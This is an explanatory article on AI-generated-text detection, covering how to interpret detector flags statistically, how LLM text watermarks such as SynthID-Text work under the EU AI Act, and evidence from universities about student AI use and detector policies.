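A detector's error rates describe how often it misclassifies texts whose origin the tester already knows. A teacher or editor who sees a flag is trying to infer the text's origin from it. For that they need the flag's predictive value, which is the share of flagged texts that are LLM-generated.

### From error rates to predictive value

Suppose a detector catches 90% of LLM-generated texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and a university runs it on 10,000 essays. If an LLM wrote 10% of them, the detector flags 900 of those 1,000 and 90 of the 9,000 that students wrote, so 91% of its flags are right. If an LLM wrote only 1% of the essays, the detector flags 90 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 48% of its flags are right.

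Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Call the base rate b, the share of LLM-generated texts that the detector catches s, and the false positive rate f. A share bs of all the texts are LLM-generated and flagged, and a share (1 − b)f are human-written and flagged. The predictive value is the first share divided by the total:

$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

| Base rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Predictive value |
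|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 900 | 9 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

When LLM-generated texts are rare, lowering the false positive rate helps far more than raising the catch rate. Even if the detector in the second row caught every LLM-generated essay, only 50% of its flags would be correct. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers a detector that correctly classifies 95% of human texts and 95% of LLM-generated ones. If one essay in a hundred is LLM-generated, 16% of its flags are correct; if half are, 95% are correct.

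A university usually has to guess the base rate, but it can still do a useful check if it measures the detector's false positive rate on old human texts, as Wheeler recommends in a blog post. At a 1% false positive rate, 10,000 essays produce at most about 100 wrong flags on average, whatever the base rate. If the detector flags 990 essays, roughly nine in ten of the flags must be right. If it flags 189, more than half could be wrong.

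A false positive rate measured on one genre can be badly wrong for another. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3* that, in Pangram's own tests, version 3.3 of its detector wrongly flagged 0.02% of English academic texts and 0.49% of poems. They also warn that false positives are more common in bullet-point lists, technical manuals and dense mathematics.

A high predictive value can still leave many people wrongly flagged. *Accused* (2023) takes the 0.02% false positive rate that the company Copyleaks claims and applies it to a university where 20,000 students each submit 20 assignments a year. If the students wrote everything themselves, the detector would wrongly flag 80 assignments. If an LLM wrote a tenth of them and the detector caught 90% of those, 99.8% of its flags would be right, but 72 would be wrong, and the university would need a way to find them.

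The risk also grows when someone searches a writer's whole output for a flag. The essayist deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, estimates that he has published about 18,000 paragraphs since ChatGPT came out. Suppose he wrote them all without an LLM. Even at one error in 10,000, which is generous to the detector for such short texts, about two would be wrongly flagged. If the errors were independent, an accuser who checked every paragraph would have about a four in five chance of finding at least one wrong flag.

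### What the percentage means

A result of "100% AI" from Pangram or Turnitin describes how much of the text was flagged, although many people take it to mean that the detector is certain. The documentation for Pangram's *Python package* defines the figure as the fraction of text classified as AI-written, and Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* gives a similar definition. GPTZero's percentage is the detector's confidence in its verdict on the whole document, so a 60% score from GPTZero does not mean the same thing as a 60% score from Turnitin.

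The percentage can also be a crude measure of how much of a text is AI-written. deBoer added 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 words he had written in 2017, and Pangram rated the result 100% AI with high confidence, though the true share was 23%. Pangram's founder replied that the version then in use judged segments of roughly 150 to 350 words, so a short text might get a single verdict. Pangram also rated a section of about 300 words in one of deBoer's essays 100% AI, but the whole 5,000-word essay 100% human. Nobody else can check deBoer's claim that he wrote all of it, but the two verdicts can't both be right.

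A confidence figure given as a probability depends on the base rate, which is the share of documents that are LLM-written. GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?* explains a 90% score as being right 90% of the time on similar documents. Suppose 98% of a detector's flags are right on a collection that is half LLM-generated, which means 49 right flags for every wrong one. In a class where an LLM wrote one essay in a hundred, the same detector would give 49 right flags for every 99 wrong ones, so only 33% of its flags would be right. Some confidence labels are not probabilities. According to *Pangram 4*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, Pangram's "High" label measures how strongly the model favours one answer, and Pangram does not present it as a calibrated chance of being right.

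The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's false positive rate on old admissions essays rose about tenfold when they counted "mixed" verdicts as flags and accepted lower confidence. In the table above, at a base rate of 1%, a tenfold rise lowers the probability that a flagged text is AI-written from 90% to 48%.

A detector's score doesn't show how someone used an LLM. CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, notes that a detector can't tell whether an LLM generated a paragraph or tidied up one the student had drafted. Schnell separates four claims that people tend to conflate: the text resembles LLM output, an LLM produced it, this student used the LLM, and that use broke the rules. A detector provides evidence for the first claim and perhaps the second. Using an LLM can even make a text less likely to be flagged. When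 Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays in their 2023 study, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%.

A percentage can also change how people read the text. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese course paper, each with an invented detection report. Teachers whose report showed 7% AI gave the paper 73 out of 100 on average. Those who saw 87% gave it 61, and those who saw 87% with suspicious sentences in red gave it 52. Marks fell for logical structure as well as originality. A teacher might reasonably give LLM-written work less credit for originality, but the argument was the same in every copy. The study used only one paper, and few of the teachers had used a detector before, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Still,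 reading and marking the work before opening the report takes no extra work and avoids the problem.

### Why a second detector may add little

Someone who doubts a flag may try another detector, which helps more if the two detectors make different mistakes. In the earlier example of a university with a 1% base rate, the first detector flagged 90 LLM-generated essays and 99 human ones. If a second detector has the same error rates but its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it flags 81 of those 90 LLM-generated essays and about one of the 99 human ones. About 99% of the essays flagged by both detectors are then LLM-generated.

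Now suppose that both detectors react to plain, predictable wording, and the second flags half of the human essays that the first flagged. Both detectors flag the same 81 LLM-generated essays and about 50 human ones, so only about 62% of the double-flagged essays are LLM-generated. If the second detector flagged the same essays as the first, it would add no information.

The detectors of 2023 tended to make the same mistakes. According to Schnell, all seven in Liang and colleagues' study wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. Their false positive rate averaged 61%, so if their errors had been unrelated, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most. The 18 essays had especially predictable wording.

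A second detector can add more evidence if it works differently from the first. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared Binoculars, which uses word probabilities, with a trained classifier that Pangram has released openly. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Two detectors from Pangram were less independent. On a benchmark of machine-written text, the company's commercial product missed 36% of the texts that its open model missed, but only 4% of those that the open model caught. A second clean result from the same company is therefore weak reassurance. The study could not establish whether the two Pangram detectors' false flags also overlap, because the commercial product made almost none.

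Asking a chatbot for a second opinion raises the same doubt. Desai and colleagues found that leading chatbots agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of 1,000 new news articles. Much of that agreement may come from both being right. But the chatbots also tended to cite the same features, such as hedged assertions, and these match what earlier research found in AI writing. A chatbot's list of suspicious phrases therefore explains a verdict about style, and it should not count as further evidence alongside a flag that may rest on the same phrases.

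### Matching the response to the evidence

How good a flag needs to be depends on what someone plans to do with it. Suppose that acting on a right flag does an amount of good B, and acting on a wrong one does an amount of harm C. If the predictive value is p, acting does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If wrongly rejecting an honest paper does 99 times as much harm as correctly rejecting an LLM-generated one does good, an institution should reject a flagged paper only if there is at least a 99% chance that it is LLM-generated. The ratios in this table are judgments, and each institution should replace them with its own.

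| Response | Harm if wrong, compared with good if right | Predictive value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Count flags across a collection | No individual is affected | None, but the error rates must be known |
| Look closer | One ninth | 10% |
| Ask the writer | Equal | 50% |
| Label the text | 19 times | 95% |
| Reject the text | 99 times | 99% |
| Punish the writer | Varies with the penalty | A flag alone is not enough |

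Counting can work even with a poor detector, because the errors can be subtracted. If F is the share of texts flagged, the base rate is approximately

$$b = \frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

With 189 flags in 10,000 texts, this gives (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 1%, which is correct. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used a more elaborate version of this calculation. Pangram's open model had wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that mixed English with another language, so its flag on one such page is very weak evidence of AI use. The researchers could still estimate that about 20% of such pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026, by correcting for those errors and adding evidence from Binoculars. The estimate depends on the false positive rate staying roughly the same over the years.

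Reading a flagged text more closely takes a few minutes and doesn't affect the writer, so even the 48% flag justifies it. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance from the law firm Steptoe, recommends treating a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. Being called to a meeting can distress an honest student, who may spend a week worrying about it. A teacher who talks to every student about their essay can follow up on weaker flags, because the conversation no longer implies suspicion.

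A public label can damage someone's reputation before anyone has established the facts. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged it. The author disputes the flag. Rejection does less harm when someone can reverse it, so a mail filter needs less certainty to move a message to a folder the recipient can search than to delete it.

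Punishment needs more than a flag, even one that is 99% likely to be right. That probability is an average over everyone whose work the detector flags, and some people's natural style triggers detectors more often. *AI and academic misconduct*, from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, describes a case in which a student said that the software had flagged an earlier essay and the university had agreed it was wrong. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of a particular student's essays instead of 1%, a flag that would normally be 91% likely to be right is only 33% likely to be right for that student. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view* warns that the score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and GPTZero gives similar advice about discipline.

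### Evidence beyond the flag

The best supporting evidence is something common among LLM users and rare among honest writers. Suppose an investigator finds a feature that is ten times as common in LLM-generated essays as in human ones and is unrelated to the style that triggered the detector. If a flag alone means a 48% chance that an essay was LLM-generated, a flag on an essay with that feature means a 90% chance. A feature that is equally common in both groups doesn't change the probability, however suspicious it looks.

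Leftover chatbot phrases are among the strongest signs of AI-written text. An offer to "make this more formal" at the end of a paragraph strongly suggests that someone pasted in a chatbot's reply. It doesn't show how much of the remaining text they pasted, and anyone who proofreads will remove it. An essay about chatbots may also quote such phrases.

Invented references are useful evidence because anyone can check them without a detector. An institution can also penalise them under its ordinary rules on accuracy, without establishing who wrote the essay. They are weaker evidence that an LLM wrote it, because the student may have used a chatbot only to format the bibliography, or may have copied details badly. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a student who blamed the errors on the number of sources, then supplied the correct references along with earlier drafts. An investigator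 should distinguish a wrong page number from an article that doesn't exist.

A document's version history supports the writer's account if it shows hours of writing and revision. If a finished essay appears in one paste, that is a reason to ask how it was written. But someone can retype a chatbot's answer slowly, and an honest writer may draft in another program or on paper. An LLM can also produce notes and drafts. Drafts from before the deadline, especially ones a supervisor has already seen, are harder to fake than drafts that appear after an accusation. CELT warns that tracking everyone's process has risks, and that extra paperwork can distract students from the assignment.

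Talking to the writer can produce evidence that isn't in the text. Schnell compares it to Turing's imitation game, where the questioner can follow up a surprising answer. An examiner might ask why the writer chose an example, or change an assumption and ask whether the argument still holds. In one OIA case, a student admitted to examiners using AI on a dissertation without declaring it. These conversations can also mislead, because a student who speaks well can learn an essay written by an LLM, and anxiety can make it hard for a student to explain their own work.

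Questioners can also get it wrong. According to OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university gave a student zero after they did not show a good understanding of their work in a viva (an oral examination). The student said a long delay since submission had affected their recall, and the OIA found their complaint justified. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem describes a student who said they had looked up synonyms on Google, which the panel recorded as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. Prompt meetings, open questions and a record that the student can correct would reduce both risks.

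All of this evidence should be able to count for or against the accusation. An investigator who treats a poor interview as proof of guilt but a good one as a sign of careful preparation isn't testing the accusation. The experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that people who have seen a high score may interpret everything else in light of it, so it helps if someone who hasn't seen the report compares the drafts or earlier work.

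The burden of proof should fall on the person making the accusation, partly because an honest writer often can't prove that they didn't use an LLM. The OIA's *Academic misconduct tips for providers* puts this burden on the university. Students may offer notes and drafts, but they do not have to prove their innocence. The standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. A 91% flag does not meet this standard on its own, because it is evidence about the text's wording and the university has to show that the student broke a particular rule. The OIA partly upheld one complaint because a university had not shown what evidence led its panel to conclude that the student's AI use amounted to misconduct.

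### A checklist for acting on flags

1. Decide which harm or broken rule matters, and what counts as a flag, before running the detector.
2. Run it on at least several hundred human texts of the same kind and length from before 2022. Compare the share it flags there with the share it flags now. If the second is only twice the first, about half the flags are probably wrong.
3. Find out whether the percentage is a share of the text or a level of confidence, and don't act on texts shorter than the product's stated minimum.
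4. Set the most severe response that a flag can trigger on its own. For a university this might be a conversation, for an editor a closer reading, and for a mail administrator a move to the spam folder.
5. Read the text before the report, then look for evidence that doesn't depend on style. Ask how often an honest writer would show the same thing.
6. Tell the writer exactly what the accusation is, and let them answer before anyone decides. Mail recipients need a way to recover blocked messages.
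7. Keep a count of the flags that turn out to be wrong, and repeat the test whenever the detector changes.

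## Watermarks and the European duty to mark generated text

Detectors that judge style can wrongly flag the same person repeatedly because they write a bit like an LLM. A watermark, the hidden pattern that a provider puts into its model's word choices, avoids this because people who write without the provider's secret key match the pattern only by chance, however plainly they write and whatever their first language. A tester can calculate how often chance will produce a given match, but has to run trials on human texts to find the false positive rate of a style-based detector.

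The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce. Independent experts have written a voluntary code on how to do this, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). It makes detection without a mark optional, on the grounds that such detection was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards. Marking also suits a union with 24 official languages. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) found that Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, performed consistently across languages, while a trained detector did badly on languages missing from its training data.

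### How the key leaves a mark

An LLM normally uses a random number to choose among the likely next words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". SynthID-Text uses a secret key and the preceding words to make such choices, instead of a random number.

Software combines the key with the last four tokens to give each token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The same key and the same four tokens always give the same numbers, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model then draws two candidates for the next token according to its usual probabilities. If one has a 1 and the other a 0, the model chooses the one with the 1. Otherwise it chooses between them at random.

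Suppose the model can continue the weather sentence only with "grey" (50%), "overcast" (30%) or "wet" (20%). The key gives "overcast" a 1 and the other two a 0, so "overcast" wins if it turns up in either of the two draws (a 51% chance, or 1 − 0.7²). If the preceding four words were different, the 0s and 1s might be reversed, and "overcast" would win only if it turned up in both draws (a 9% chance). The average of 51% and 9% is 30%, the model's own probability, and the same holds for any other set of 0s and 1s averaged with its opposite. Over a long text, the model therefore doesn't favour any word more than it otherwise would.

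To test a text, the detector works out the 0s and 1s again from the key and counts how many of the chosen words had a 1. It doesn't need the LLM for this. A person without the key picks a word with a 1 half the time. In the toy model, the two draws are different words 62% of the time, and the winner then has a 1 three times in four. When both draws are the same word, the key has nothing to choose between, and the chance is one half:

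$$0.62 \times 0.75 + 0.38 \times 0.5 = 0.655$$

If every word offers a choice like this one, about 65.5% of the words in marked text have a 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. The difference is hard to detect in a single sentence but easy to detect over a page.

| Words | Average 1s without the mark | Average 1s with it | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 1 in 6 |
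| 50 | 25 | 33 | 1 in 60 |
| 100 | 50 | 66 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 200 | 100 | 131 | 1 in 140,000 |

The marked text's surplus of 1s grows in proportion to the number of words n, while the random variation in unmarked text grows only with its square root. Measured in standard deviations, the surplus is

$$\frac{0.155\,n}{\sqrt{n}/2} = 0.31\sqrt{n}$$

so four times as much text gives twice the separation. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, uses a score of this kind to test for SynthID-Text.

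A tester can therefore fix the false positive rate before seeing any text. To keep it below one in 10,000 in the toy example, the tester flags a 200-word text only if at least 127 of its words have a 1. About three-quarters of marked texts reach that threshold. For a 400-word text the threshold is 238, and more than 99% of marked texts reach it.

The real system gets more evidence out of each word. In most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used a knockout tournament of 30 rounds, with new 0s and 1s in each round. The detector averages these numbers, written g, over all m rounds and T tokens:

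$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here x is the token in the text and r is the number computed from the key and the four tokens before x. Later rounds add less than early ones, because each round leaves less choice for the next.

The calculated error rate depends on using a simple score like this one. Google DeepMind also developed a detector that learns from examples how to weigh the evidence, but *TextSeal* reports that this detector's accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text, so it had to be retrained for each new setting. Style-based detectors have the same problem. The calculation also assumes that each word is a separate trial. If a text repeats a five-word phrase, the last word gets the same numbers every time, so a careful tester counts it once.

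Providers worried that a watermark would make their models write worse. The "green list" scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) raises the probability of certain words, which can distort the text, while SynthID-Text in its usual setting leaves the average probabilities unchanged. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses from Google's Gemini chatbot. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both well within what chance would produce. SynthID-Text does make a model's answers to the same question vary somewhat less.

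### What Article 50 and the Code require

Article 50 of the AI Act puts different duties on providers, such as OpenAI, and on deployers, who use AI systems in their work. Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

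Deployers have a much narrower duty for text. They must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that checks an LLM's draft and takes responsibility for it can therefore publish it without a label, but the LLM's provider must still mark the text. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that ordinary marketing and one-to-one messages to clients don't automatically count as matters of public interest. So much of the LLM-generated text that people read will have no visible label, and the provider's mark will help them only if someone tests for it.

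The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's guide to the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. The Code came out on 10 June. Companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply.

For most kinds of content, the Code asks for both signed metadata, which is information attached to a file, and a watermark in the content itself. Word documents and PDFs need both, but text in a chat window or on a web page needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which leaves out many emails, product reviews and social media posts. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this threshold because current methods are at least basically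 reliable at that length, and they expect it to fall as methods improve.

Signatories must also provide a free detector, because a mark is useless to people who can't test for it, though providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use. For now, the Code lets providers restrict the test for free-form text to verified experts, because it may give misleading or low-confidence results. These experts include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, and educational and civil society organisations. Providers must not keep copies of submitted text, which should matter to an editor with an unpublished manuscript.

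The Code requires signatories to demonstrate low error rates but doesn't set a maximum, so an institution should ask each provider for the false positive rate at the length of text it plans to test. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a public signpost in the text that indicates which detector to use. Until then, checking a text for every provider's mark may require a separate request to each provider, so the institution should also ask how many tests it will need.

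By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, and 103 of them had signed the section on marking. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those 103. Amazon and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

### What the companies have done

In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had had a watermark for ChatGPT's text and a detector ready for about a year. OpenAI's staff disagreed about releasing them. Marking the text seemed responsible, but some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked theirs. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, gives another reported reason for not releasing the watermark, which is that people could get round it.

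Both reasons are stronger for a company acting alone. If only ChatGPT marks its text, students who want to hide their use of an LLM can switch to a rival, so OpenAI loses customers and teachers gain little. A rule that covers every provider removes much of that disadvantage but doesn't solve the technical problem.

OpenAI now marks text only where it has to or where a customer asks. In October 2026 it announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the EU. Business customers who use its models through the API, the interface for other software, can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, 2026). A school in Canada therefore can't expect to find the mark in essays from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology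 with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to the detector first. Its public checking tool covers images and audio (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 have had the mark from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support it. For all of them except Claude Opus 3, this includes text generated by customers through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The mark contains no information about the user or the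 conversation.

Anthropic's detector for text is not yet public. It is in private preview for the kinds of organisations the Code lists and for some businesses that must check their own output. A university can apply for access, but a teacher can't paste an essay into a website to check it. Anthropic also has a free public checker for files, but it reads signed metadata and can't find a watermark in pasted text.

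Google has the most experience with marking text. It added SynthID-Text to the Gemini website and app in 2024. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of the watermark in text from Gemini's API, which was consistent with what Google had said about where it was used. Google has also released the code for SynthID-Text, and InfoQ (2026) describes the system as part of Gemini's production infrastructure.

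### Where the mark is faint or missing

Each provider's key can detect only that provider's watermark. Suppose LLMs wrote 10% of a set of essays, Claude wrote a third of those, and Anthropic's detector catches three-quarters of Claude's work. If the detector finds no watermark in an essay, the chance that an LLM wrote it falls only from 10% to about 8%. Adding OpenAI's and Google's detectors would help, but not with models that people run on their own computers. Whoever runs such a model controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to enforce watermarks on these models, and they recommend using watermarks alongside other kinds of detector.

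A watermark is harder to detect in text where the model had little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the key can't affect the next word. Factual statements, arithmetic and most computer code have many such places. In the toy example, if half the words were fixed like this, the surplus of 1s per word would halve, and a tester would need four times as much text for the same confidence.

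Mixing marked and unmarked text has a similar effect. If 200 words of a 1,000-word essay are marked, about 531 of its words will have a 1, instead of the 500 expected without a watermark. An unmarked essay would have that many by chance about 3% of the time. Testing each paragraph separately would find the marked passage more easily, but every extra test adds another chance of a false match.

Changing one word spoils the evidence at five places, its own and the next four, because each word's numbers depend on the four tokens before it. If someone replaces a tenth of the words at random, about 59% of the evidence survives (0.9⁵), and the tester needs nearly three times as much text to compensate. If someone replaces a third, only 13% survives, and the tester needs more than 50 times as much. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's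 own tests also showed that editing can weaken its mark.

Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but argues that the result may no longer count as AI-generated. That is fair if a person did the rewriting. But if someone pastes Claude's essay into a model that doesn't mark its output and asks for a paraphrase, nearly every word still comes from an LLM. Humanisers can automate this kind of rewriting. The Code forbids signatories to sell or promote tools for removing marks, but a company that sells humanisers has no reason to sign.

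A detected watermark shows that a model probably helped write the text, but not whose ideas the text contains. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own releases could end up with watermarked text. The risk is small for a light clean-up, because nearly all the words are still the writer's and the corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected. The risk is greater for translation, because Claude chooses every word. People who translate their own writing with an LLM are therefore no safer from a watermark than from a style-based detector.

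The calculated false positive rate also covers only accidental errors. One known attack that Dathathri and colleagues list is spoofing, in which someone produces text that passes the test although the watermarked model didn't write it. Even without technical skill, anyone can paste a few hundred words from Claude into a document and attribute them to somebody else.

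## Student work

Most teachers can't yet test an essay for a watermark. If they suspect a chatbot wrote it, they have to rely on a style-based detector or their own judgment, or set a different kind of assignment. Many prominent universities have switched off their detectors since 2023, but a large share of American schoolteachers use one.

### What a detector would protect

Lecturers set essays because students learn by writing them and because the marks give some idea of how much they learned. An LLM can undermine both purposes. *Making AI work for students* (2026), a report by the Office for Students (England's university regulator) and the charity Advance HE, warns that students who hand over their reading, research and problem-solving to AI can miss the struggle that builds knowledge. Students also have less reason to learn if AI can complete the assessment.

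*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) describes an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students who had an AI tool and feedback from lecturers did best. Those who had the tool but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident. The result suggests that students can't easily tell when AI has replaced their learning, though diagnosing a patient is not much like writing an essay.

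A detector protects learning only indirectly, by making it riskier for students to skip the work. It can't show that a student who wrote every word understood what they wrote. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) found that the gap between submitting work and understanding it existed before AI, and that assessment design is widening it.

One student who did their own work complained in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey that classmates who used AI were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work". This apparent advantage can lead students to use AI when they would rather not. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a blog post about the regulator's research, reports that some students felt pressure to use AI because it seemed the most reliable way to get a good grade, even when they doubted that it would help them learn.

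Universities also worry that employers will stop trusting degrees, though there is little sign of this so far. According to the House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026), the share of employers who called degrees important in a government survey rose from 18% in 2022 to 20% in 2024. But the first students to have ChatGPT for nearly all of a three-year degree graduated in 2025, after the 2024 survey.

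### How much markers miss

The best-known test of whether markers notice LLM-written work took place at the University of Reading in summer 2023. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) used accounts for 33 invented students to submit 63 sets of answers by GPT-4, alongside 1,134 from real students. Students took the exams at home for five psychology modules. Three exams asked for four short answers of up to 200 words each, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 a one-sentence prompt containing the exam question and submitted its answers almost unedited. The markers did not know about the study.

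Markers flagged four of the 63 GPT-4 submissions for any kind of misconduct, so 94% went unnoticed, and only two of the four flags mentioned AI. None of the 17 essays were flagged. With so few submissions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 15%. GPT-4's marks were on average just over half a degree class higher than the students', and only 16% of the real submissions scored above its median. Its marks were lower than the students' on the one final-year module, but only three of its submissions were for that module. Some of the real students may have used ChatGPT, so the study doesn't cleanly compare AI with unaided students.

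The 94% figure measures only how the markers performed, because the exam software had no AI detector. Today's best commercial products would probably have flagged most of the essays, but the short answers and any work that students had edited would have been harder to detect. Scarfe and colleagues expect that real cheats would edit their work.

Surveys give some idea of how many students submit LLM-generated text. Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the British think tank HEPI in December 2025. They found that 94% had used generative AI for assessed work, but this includes asking a chatbot to explain a concept, which 61% had done. A quarter had edited AI-generated text and put it into assessed work. In answer to a separate question, 12% said they had included AI-generated text directly, up from 3% in the 2024 survey and 8% in the 2025 survey.

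These are shares of students who have ever done it, so the share of essays that an LLM wrote could be much lower. Students may also underreport it. 15% considered it acceptable to put AI text directly into assessed work, so some of those who did it may not have thought they were cheating.

The same survey suggests that fear of detection deters people. In it, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. The fear also affects students who don't use AI. One described a "constant worry" about detectors despite never having written an assignment with AI, and another avoided certain words in case they triggered a flag.

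The regulator and Advance HE spoke to 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions between June and September 2026. They concluded that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge the assessments are meant to test. They also found that students are often unsure what the rules allow, and that universities usually can't prove whether a student followed them. Many of the students were frustrated that their institutions did not seem able to tell human work from AI work.

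The Office for Students report also concludes that detectors do not identify AI use consistently and reliably. That is fair for edited or disguised text, but too pessimistic about how the best products perform on English prose generated from a plain prompt. The research drew on conversations and existing literature, so it is better evidence of how universities see the problem than of how well current detectors work.

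### Why some universities gave up detectors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, four months after its release. In *Guidance on AI detection and why we’re disabling Turnitin’s AI detector* (2023), the university wrote that Turnitin had turned the feature on with less than a day's notice and no option to turn it off, and would not explain in detail how it worked. Vanderbilt also cited evidence of bias against non-native writers. Its best-known argument is that, at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022.

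No detector flagged those 750 papers, because Turnitin's didn't exist in 2022. Vanderbilt used and tested the tool for several months before making its decision, but its statement gives no count of errors from those tests.

Washington State University made a similar calculation when it cancelled its contract for the detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo from the provost's office to instructors, Davis (2026) wrote that the detector had analysed 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024 and, at a false positive rate of 1%, had probably flagged "almost 1,485" of them wrongly. The number of assessments was an actual count, but the university assumed the error rate. The 1% also applies only to work that students wrote themselves, so 1,485 would be a little too high even if the rate were right.

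The result depends almost entirely on the assumed false positive rate. Desai and colleagues tested another product, Pangram, and put an upper limit of about 0.03% on its rate. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 45 wrong flags. Washington State didn't use Pangram, and its students' essays may be harder to classify than the texts in that test. Neither Vanderbilt nor Washington State published a rate measured on essays its own students wrote before ChatGPT.

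Neither university reported how many papers the detector flagged, which would help show what share of its flags were wrong. Turnitin reported that, worldwide, its detector rated an average of 3.3% of English submissions between April and August 2023 as at least 80% AI-written. As a rough estimate, if false flags made up no more than 1% of submissions, at most about three in ten flags were wrong. At that rate, a flag would justify a closer look but not a punishment.

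Some instructors at Washington State had used it that way. A post on the faculty senate's website, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, reports that a flag prompted them to compare a submission with the student's earlier writing. They objected that the university had cancelled the tool largely because of accusations based only on a detector, which its rules already prohibited. They also asked for the data behind the memo's claim that false accusations were causing growing distress among students. The published response accepted that instructors should have had more notice but defended the decision, citing the false positive rate and complaints from students.

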